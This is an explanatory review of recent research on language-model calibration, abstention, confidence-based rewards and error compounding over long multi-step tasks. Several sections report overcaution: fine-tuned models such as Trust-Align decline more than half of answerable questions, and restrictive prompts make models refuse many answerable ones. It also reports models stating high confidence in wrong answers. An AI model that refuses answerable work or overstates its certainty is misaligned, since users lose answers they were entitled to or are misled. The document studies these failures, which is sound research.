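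*ConfidenceBench* concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score matches Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, so the difference between the top two is too small to show much. Stronger evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge comes from lower in the ranking, where some reasonably accurate models did worse than the random baseline.

Results also depend on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tests question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its answers were in the 90–100% band, so a cut-off below 90% would exclude very few of them. In one set of 123 answers, only five had a stated confidence below 90%, and four of those were wrong. Confidence below 90% may therefore be a useful sign of error, but five answers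 are too few to be sure. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of scores and was better calibrated.

Some slightly older models did better on mathematical proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, the errors were 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Opus, so a user could reasonably rely on those answers, but Gemini's error was 0.12. Opus's accuracy was only 41%, so a model doesn't need high accuracy to judge its answers fairly well.

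Models have much more difficulty forecasting whether they can solve a research problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's forecasts averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

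The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by giving every problem a 50% chance. But its AUROC was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, so its estimates had some value for ranking problems. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician would be wrong to expect success on a problem the model rated at 80%, but could still save time by starting with the highest-rated ones.

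That AUROC rests on only nine successes, and several of those were linked, since one argument settled two problems and another settled three. The study shows that the model greatly overestimated what it could do. But the failures weren't hallucinations in the usual sense, because the model made partial progress on most of the other problems without claiming a solution.

### Does thinking longer improve calibration?

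Thinking tends to improve calibration when it helps a model check or improve its answer. When the model lacks a fact, more thinking often makes it more confident without producing more correct answers.

The best evidence for a benefit comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same base. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a Qwen model trained to reason had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version, so its confidence was much closer to its success rate. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 73% and 72%, so the improvement didn't come from knowing more. But the AUROC rose only from 0.77 to 0.78, which means the reasoning model's confidence was hardly better at picking out its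 errors.

To see why, the team interrupted the models' thinking at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved gradually as they thought, while ordinary models' calibration did not. Calibration got worse when the team removed passages in which the models considered alternatives or went back over their work. Ordinary models' calibration also improved after they saw examples of this kind of thinking. These tests suggest that the checking itself improves calibration. However, some of the reasoning models rarely considered their confidence on their own, so the researchers had to prompt them to do it.

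Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, instead varied the effort setting of two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA's hard science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did. On questions that a model got wrong at every setting, ECE rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. Because all of those answers were wrong, ECE equals the model's average confidence in them, so both models became more confident in wrong answers.

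The improvement on GPQA may not reflect better self-assessment. A model that always gives 90% confidence becomes better calibrated whenever its accuracy rises towards 90%. Mei and colleagues found a strong link between higher accuracy and lower ECE for all four models they tested, though it was weaker for Claude. AUROC would have helped separate better self-assessment from higher accuracy, but their main measures don't include it.

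Results for more recent models are also mixed. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then barely changed at high effort, at 0.121. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash 384 tokens of thinking instead of none raised its overconfidence about climate statements from 6 to 21 points. This result is weaker evidence here because the model had to guess how confident experts were in each statement, rather than judge its own answers.

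The training that produces reasoning models can itself make them overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse because the model was also very confident in its wrong answers. The model ran without extended thinking, so the overconfidence came from the training.

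Mei and colleagues gave a model's thinking to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws and rate the answer again. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### A circuit for answering or abstaining

Researchers can also look for signs of uncertainty inside a model. A language model processes text in layers, and the parts of each layer add their outputs to a running total. The final total determines how likely each possible next token is. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched ten open models, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, for the parts that determine whether a reply starts with an answer or with something like "I don't know".

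The margin for each question is the score of the most likely token that doesn't begin an abstention, minus the score of the most likely token that does. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models tended to answer that 27%.

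To find the parts responsible, the team attached an adjustable gate to each part of the model and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to close all the gates, and separately to open them all. They labelled parts commitment-promoting if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if their gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open. Together they made up about 5% of the parts in a typical model. The commitment-promoting parts were more common in earlier layers, so the push to abstain tended to come late, when it often wasn't enough to change the decision.

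The team then multiplied the outputs of these parts by up to three and measured both kinds of mistake.

| Change to the model | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting parts strengthened | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting parts strengthened | 41.5% | 19.7% |

These results show that the parts affect the decision. Although each change reduced one kind of mistake, it increased the other by about the same amount, so strengthening the parts made the models more or less cautious but no better at telling which questions to decline.

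Removing the abstention-promoting parts made models switch to answering more often than to abstaining, as expected. But removing the commitment-promoting parts also made models answer more, and it lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average. These parts evidently help a model distinguish the two kinds of question, so "commitment-promoting" does not fully describe what they do.

Nguyen and colleagues improved the decisions by training a small separate network to read the outputs of these parts. The share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and the share of answerable questions that were declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. So much of the information the models needed was present but was lost when the outputs were added together. On two unfamiliar sets of questions, accuracy rose by about seven points. Another detector, which reads a model's internal activity more broadly, had nearly the same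 AUROC, so the information isn't confined to this circuit.

All these tests concern unanswerable questions, so they don't show whether a model can tell that it has forgotten a particular birthday. Earlier studies that Nguyen and colleagues cite are closer to that problem. They found circuits that detect whether a person or thing is familiar to the model, and traced some hallucinations to those circuits misfiring.

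### Knowing more and knowing one's limits

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more reliable mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. They conjecture that a model may never be able to separate all its right answers from its wrong ones, because it may not contain the information to do so.

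They cite published AUROC values for factual questions, which are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75% of its answers right and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors from 25% of its answers to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would go from 75 right and 25 wrong to about 36 right and 2 wrong, and would decline the other 62. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

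The simulation shows that even a well-calibrated model can lose many correct answers by abstaining, but how many depends on how its confidence scores are distributed. Many of the published values also come from older models such as GPT-4. Some 2026 results look better. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro with nearly the same accuracy. If it had only become more cautious, it would probably have lost more correct answers.

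On the later version of that test, about 8% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were wrong, and it answered 59% of all the questions correctly. If it could have reached 75% by answering every question, a higher accuracy than any model has recorded, then it lost about a fifth of its right answers by abstaining. Measuring the real loss would require making the model guess when it would otherwise abstain, but these figures suggest that the trade-off can be much milder than the simulation implies.

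Yona and colleagues propose that models express doubt rather than only answer plainly or abstain. If a model is 60% confident in each of ten answers, abstaining from all of them loses about six right ones. Saying "I think so, but I'm not sure" keeps those six and warns the user that any of the ten could be wrong. The model's wording should match how likely it is to give the same answer again, which the researchers call faithful uncertainty. This goal is easier than knowing what is true, because it depends only on the model's own behaviour. It would not catch errors that the model makes every time. The researchers call these honest mistakes and expect that only more knowledge will fix them.

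Some critics object that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark a single date or line of code as doubtful without hedging everything. Another objection is that models may contain a better signal of truth that researchers haven't learned to read. The commit-abstain study partly supports this, because a small network made better decisions than the models themselves, though only about unanswerable questions. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact.

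SimpleQA grades some hedged guesses more strictly than AA-Omniscience does. If a developer trained a model to express doubt, as the position paper recommends, the model's measured hallucination rate could therefore fall on AA-Omniscience but stay the same on SimpleQA.

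## Can a model learn to abstain without losing correct answers?

A model can learn to withhold many more wrong answers than right ones, but it nearly always withholds some right ones too. Much of the effect of prompting and training is to make the model more cautious. In a few experiments, the model or a checker attached to it also became better at picking out wrong answers.

### Caution or better judgement?

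Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Applying a confidence cut-off, so that it withholds the answers it is least confident in, might leave 45 right and 10 wrong. Training that produces the same result has only made the model more cautious, because the cut-off could have done that without training. But if the trained model gets 55 right and 10 wrong, the trade-off has improved, because it loses only 5 right answers instead of 15 to avoid 30 wrong ones.

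You can't tell the two cases apart from a higher net score alone, because it would rise in both, from 20 to 35 in one and from 20 to 45 in the other. The best test is to compare the trained model with the original model plus a cut-off for answering, set so that both attempt the same number of questions. If the original model answers everything, any added caution in the trained model looks like progress.

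### Stating the stakes in the prompt

The easiest method changes only the instructions. In the I-CALM prompt, Zong and colleagues instruct the model to report its confidence, tell it how many points each outcome earns, and give it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. An answer with a probability *q* of being right earns 2*q* − 1 points on average, so abstaining earns more when *q* is below 0.7.

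The table gives GPT-5 mini's results for 100 typical PopQA questions, calculated from the published rates. The researchers set the confidence cut-off to allow as many answers as I-CALM did.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

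The I-CALM prompt kept many correct answers that the plain instruction lost. However, the cut-off did slightly better with the same number of attempts, so I-CALM didn't improve this model's trade-off. I-CALM beat the cut-off on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a small Llama model. Averaged over the three models, its score for well-aimed abstention (0 for random, 1 for perfect) was 28.7% higher than that of the best alternative with the same number of attempts.

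GPT-5 mini didn't follow the stated payoffs closely. An answer was worth giving if it had at least a 70% chance of being right, but only about 65% of the model's answers were right. It earned about 0.34 points per question and would have earned 0.40 by declining every question. Still, when the researchers varied parts of the prompt, the points offered for abstaining had the largest effect. Asking for a confidence level kept models from abstaining indiscriminately.

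### Training on examples of "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model so that it abstains without special instructions. R-Tuning, a method from 2023, finds questions that the model gets wrong, then trains it to express uncertainty on those questions and to answer the rest.

Training a model to abstain can make it much too cautious. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target if none was right. Wrong answers from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell from 61 to 11 per hundred questions, but right answers also fell, from 23 to 10.

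R-Tuning requires the correct answer to every training question. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) used the model's own confidence instead. They had each model answer the training questions and used the token probabilities to score its confidence in each answer. They then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest scores and to repeat its own answer to the others, whether or not that answer was right.

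The study tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on 700 factual questions about people and things that didn't appear in training. The method did about as well as one that used correct answers as labels. For the largest Llama model, the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4% with the method and to 14.9% with labels. The differences between the two methods were small enough to be chance on all six models, but with 700 questions and one training run per model, the study could have missed a modest difference.

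After training, the models answered only 8% to 38% of the questions, so they lost many right answers. The largest Llama model gave about 32 right answers and 6 wrong ones per hundred questions. The original model would have given about 55 right and 45 wrong if it had answered everything. The training therefore removed most of the errors but also more than 40% of the right answers.

Asaria and colleagues didn't compare the trained models with the obvious alternative of applying the same cut-off to the original model's answers. Since the training teaches a model to imitate that cut-off, there is little reason to expect a better trade-off. The main benefit is that the trained model abstains without extra software to read its token probabilities.

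The method also misses confident errors. In an error analysis that must have used a looser cut-off, the model gave wrong answers that the signal didn't flag on 36% of all questions. Training may strengthen such errors, because the model practises repeating them. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, found a similar weakness in a very small test of a filter that checked whether repeated answers agreed.

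### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a fixed list of questions to decline. It can reward whichever response works best as the model changes. TruthRL uses three values:

reward = +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer

Averaged over all questions, this reward is the net score, so answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

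The training algorithm samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose eight responses include one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.5, so the abstentions score above it and become more likely. With five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average is +0.5, and abstaining becomes less likely. Training therefore favours abstention on questions where the model is wrong more often than right.

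For comparison, the team trained the same models with a two-valued reward that gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without documents.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
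| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen, two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Llama gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones when trained with TruthRL than with R-Tuning. Per hundred questions, the TruthRL version gave about one fewer right answer and 33 fewer wrong ones than the original Llama. When the models could also read retrieved documents, TruthRL raised Llama's right answers from 38% to 44% and reduced its wrong answers from 54% to 19%.

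The version of Llama trained with the two-valued reward is a better comparison than the original model, because this training also improves a model's answers. That version shows how well Llama could do if it never abstained. TruthRL gave about 16% fewer right answers than that version and about two-thirds fewer wrong ones.

To match this with a confidence cut-off, the always-answering version would need confidence scores with an AUROC of about 0.85, assuming the scores for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. Asaria and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 for the original Llama's token probabilities, though on different questions. So TruthRL may mostly have taught the model to act on a signal it already had. Wei and colleagues' main results don't include a confidence cut-off, so they can't show whether it did.

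The trained models also still answered hard questions too often. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama gave 8 right answers and 16 wrong ones per hundred questions, although the reward made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A fixed reward like TruthRL's builds in one view of how much harm an error does. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), instead train a model to give an answer together with its confidence, so that users can choose their own cut-off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as:

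reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with 100% confidence earns 1, while a wrong answer earns −1 with 100% confidence and 0 with 0% confidence.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The table shows the average reward for each choice. With the Brier term, "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

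| Choice | Pass-or-fail reward | TruthRL | Reward with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and state 90% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.27 |
| Answer and state 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| Say "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a pass-or-fail reward favours answering, whatever confidence the model states. TruthRL favours abstaining, and the reward with the Brier term favours answering and stating 30% confidence.

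If the model states its true chance of being right, *q*, its average reward is *q*². This is never negative, so the reward gives the model no reason to abstain. It also rises with *q*, so the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A user or a program handles abstention later by discarding answers whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* points out that a logarithmic penalty, which also favours honest confidence, would not reliably encourage right answers. In the 30% case, an honest answer would earn 0.3 points on average for correctness and lose 0.61 to the penalty, for a total of −0.31. The model could score 0 instead by giving an answer it knew to be false and stating 0% confidence. Whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average than an honest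 attempt. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

These results show which behaviour the incentives favour, but training may not produce it. Even honestly reported confidence improves the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping correct ones only if it tends to be higher for correct answers.

### Stopping when information is missing

Some questions can't be answered because the user left out necessary information. A model can often detect this from the question alone, so it should lose fewer correct answers by learning to abstain on these questions than by learning to recognise which facts it has forgotten.

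Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model in each of six families. Instruction-tuned models learn from example requests and replies, without the extra training to reason. On questions from AbstentionBench and a set of school mathematics problems with one fact removed, every reasoning model did worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruction-tuned models overall did better at abstaining than at answering, mostly because of four of the six families.

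The team concludes that reasoning training made the models worse at abstaining, which agrees with AbstentionBench's comparison of two pairs of models and extends it to newer ones. But the gap between answering and abstaining would also widen if reasoning training improved only the answers, so its size overstates the damage to abstention.

In the same study, 83 people took about as long to recognise an unanswerable question as to answer an answerable one. The reasoning models tended to write more when a question was unanswerable. They usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their thinking, then kept reasoning. The models therefore had more trouble acting on the missing information than noticing it.

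The team designed a reward to shorten this extra thinking:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × *correct* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

*Correct* is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences of thinking, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose sentence 5 is the first to mention a missing number. A model that abstains after 20 sentences scores 0.625, and one that abstains after 6 scores about 0.92. A model that invents the number and answers after 20 sentences scores 0.125.

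After training with this reward, four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters abstained more often on unanswerable questions, by an average of about 15 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 17.5 according to its results section. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points, and their thinking became 44% shorter. This is a good trade, though the training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, and the prompt included a warning that information might be missing.

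A simpler reward for correctness alone also improved abstention, and it lowered accuracy by only two points. The extra efficiency term therefore mainly saved computation. Much of the gain in abstention seems to come from training on unanswerable questions and rewarding the right response to them, as Shi and colleagues found with mathematics problems. A plain length penalty shortened the reasoning most, but it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by nine points.

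### Leaving the decision to a separate checker

The clearest improvement in the trade-off comes from a method that leaves the answering model unchanged. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and trained a separate copy of it to decide which answers to show. They fine-tuned this copy on 8,000 answers that a program had marked right or wrong.

They compared it with a cut-off on the original model's confidence, after adjusting that confidence using questions with known answers. They applied both methods to the same answers. The table shows results per hundred questions at a confidence threshold of 65%.

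| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the original model's confidence | 31 | 9 | 60 |
| Learned selector | 34 | 7 | 59 |

The selector showed more right answers and fewer wrong ones with almost the same number of attempts, so caution can't explain the improvement. It also ranked answers better overall, with AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.85. Using the same 8,000 labels only to readjust the original confidence gave no benefit, because that didn't change which answers ranked highest.

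At a threshold of 85%, the original cut-off showed only two of 2,000 answers. The selector showed about 21% of them, and 89% of those were right. That is about 19 right answers per hundred questions, fewer than the 45 or so that the original model gave when it decided for itself whether to answer. But the original model also gave 34 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with about two for the selector.

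Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B itself to answer or abstain. In twelve runs, they varied the number of responses per group, the thresholds in the prompts and the penalty for errors. None of these changes helped consistently, and the best variant had a lower average score than the simple cut-off. In an earlier experiment, they found that penalising errors worked much better than a pass-or-fail reward, but again the trained model didn't clearly beat the cut-off.

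One possible reason is that the penalty can cancel out. If the model attempts an answer in all eight responses to a question, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and the change disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group average. The model learns from the penalty only if it abstains in some of the responses. The training was also short, with 504 questions, so these runs don't rule out better results from reinforcement learning.

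The selector did badly on unfamiliar questions. On NQ-Open, a set based on real search queries, it showed answers to about 10% of the questions, and the program marked 43% of those answers wrong. At the chosen thresholds, a system that always abstained would have scored higher. Strict marking explains part of this, because the program sometimes rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. After the team corrected a sample of the marks, the selector's score was close to zero, and it was unclear from the data whether the selector was better or worse than always abstaining.

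### What DeclineCraft found

The strongest evidence of over-abstention comes from a test outside the settings that developers trained for. For *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. A search program gave the models passages from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. That version covered 700 of the questions, and the other 300 were about things the wiki described only later, such as copper horse armour.

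Models could use both the passages and their own knowledge. On the 300 unanswerable questions, an abstention counted as correct only if it stated that the model lacked the knowledge to answer. A reply that copper horse armour doesn't exist counted as a failure, because the model had no way to verify that.

Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. The attempt rates for the two original models are calculated from their published accuracy.

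| Model | Correct abstentions | Answerable questions attempted | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Trust-Align 3B became far better at declining unanswerable questions, but it also declined more than half of the answerable ones and lost more than half of its correct answers. The gap between the share of unanswerable questions it declined and the share of answerable ones it declined was 33 percentage points both before and after the training, so the model became more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds of question apart. For the 7B version, the gap fell from 53 points to 32.

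Trust-Align 3B's abstentions on answerable questions were also poorly targeted. The original Qwen model scored 43% on the answerable questions Trust-Align declined and 49% on all answerable questions, so abstaining at random would have been only slightly worse.

The test was somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, because its developers trained it to answer only from the documents it receives, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. But the search program found the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so the documents-only rule can explain only a small part of the 56% that Trust-Align 3B declined.

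Abstain-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did much better. Part of its gain came from its special prompt. With that prompt, the Qwen model it started from correctly abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training raised correct abstention by 12 percentage points and reduced attempts on answerable questions by about three.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the three models along the trade-off and not beyond it. They mean that none clearly beat the best combinations achieved by the other 24 or more models in the study, many of them much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, matched Abstain-R1's correct abstentions and attempted more answerable questions. This is a demanding standard for a small model, and Abstain-R1's results are better than the conclusion suggests. Trust-Align's results are clearly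 bad.

Giving models documents improved the trade-off between abstaining and answering without any training. Across 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, one round of search raised correct abstentions from 17% to 56% and attempts on answerable questions from 91% to 97%. Some passages contained answers the models didn't know, and related passages without the answer apparently helped the models detect that they lacked it.

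More searching undid some of this. When models could request up to two more rounds of searching, correct abstentions fell to 46%, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it found a page on the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same and answered wrongly.

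Instructions could also make models abstain too often. Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt that allowed answers only from the supplied passage, on a smaller sample with one passage per question. Models declined at least 93% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the usual prompt, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones.

### From small models to commercial ones

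The models trained in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models might have better signals of their own uncertainty, which would let them abstain while losing fewer correct answers, but the evidence for better signals is mixed. In tests by Asaria and colleagues, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better in larger Llama models, but worst in the largest Qwen model.

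Most of the tests also used short factual questions in English, where a program or another model can easily grade the answer. To reward abstention in a long report or a software project, a developer must first decide which claims the model should have left out. A model trained to abstain on short questions may not do so in longer work, since models on HalluHard abstained much less in long replies than in short ones.

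Some commercial models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, have reduced their errors with little apparent loss of accuracy, but the small-model experiments can't show how Google achieved this. A three-valued reward, a separate checker and more training on unanswerable questions could each produce similar scores.

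## How do small error rates add up over many steps?

A model that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has about a 90% chance. These figures assume that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task, none of which is quite true of real models. The actual chance of success can be lower because accuracy tends to fall during a long task, or higher because models recover from some errors and many steps don't affect the result.

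### The formula

Step accuracy, written *p*, is the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. If errors are independent, the chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting *n* steps right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

success over *n* steps = *p*^*n*

Horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of success has dropped to a chosen level *s*, usually 50%. Setting *p*^*n* equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so:

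horizon length = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With a step accuracy of 99%, the 50% horizon is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | 50% horizon | 90% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 | 105 |
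| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 | about 1,050 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon ten times as long. For a 90% chance of success, a task can be only about 15% as long as the 50% horizon.

People draw opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which introduces a set of agent tests, warns that with a small error rate per step, an agent can be reliable on short tasks but almost certain to fail on long ones. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that, by the same formula, small improvements in per-step accuracy are very valuable.

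Suppose two models with step accuracies of 99% and 99.9% take a test of 100 one-step questions. The first will get about 99 right and the second will probably get all 100. They may even get the same score, since the first model has a 37% chance of a perfect score, but on average the second can work through ten times as many steps before making an error.

If a model's step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75% and 99.875%, its horizon doubles each time, growing from 69 steps to about 550. On a chart of short-test scores, these gains would look like progress coming to a halt. The formula shows that score gains can slow while horizons grow quickly, but not that real tasks work this way.

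### The running-sum experiment

A model can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, chooses a bad plan or makes a mistake in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only the last should matter. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The model needs no other knowledge and doesn't have to plan, because the sequence of words determines each step.

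The team tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion). The models had to answer without thinking first. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but their success then fell quickly. The best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

A model with constant step accuracy would need to get about 95.5% of turns right to have a 50% chance of still being correct at turn 15. Qwen3-32B therefore averaged no more than 95.5% over those turns, despite its nearly perfect start. This may be partly because the first turn is the easiest. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up one number.

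The team tested each part of the task separately to find out which was hard. The models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. They slowly got worse at adding given numbers to a running total, and did worse still when they also had to look up the numbers. The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else. Some failures were only formatting errors, such as Qwen3-8B writing its working in the space reserved for the answer.

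*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same sizes of Qwen3 on an easier task, a counter that goes up by one each turn. The models kept track of the count, although they had lost track of the running sum. The number of turns alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, and a horizon measured on one kind of step may not apply to another.

Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. This is surprising because people usually expect larger models to do better because they store more knowledge, and this task required none.

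### Self-conditioning

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just due to early mistakes carried forward.

The two likely causes were long-context decline, in which a model gets worse as its input grows longer, and self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors because it sees its own earlier errors. Both increase together in ordinary runs, so the team separated them by replacing the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with artificial ones. They controlled what share of these answers were wrong and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

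Even when every answer in the history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because the context had grown longer. When the team added errors to the history, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as the share of errors rose. The conversation was the same length each time, so the errors must have caused the extra drop.

Increasing model size solved only one of the two problems. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tend to follow a series of wrong answers with another wrong answer, and that larger models are better at continuing patterns.

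Thinking eliminated self-conditioning in this test. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have paid less attention to the history. The software removed their thinking from earlier turns, and their new thinking didn't refer back to earlier answers.

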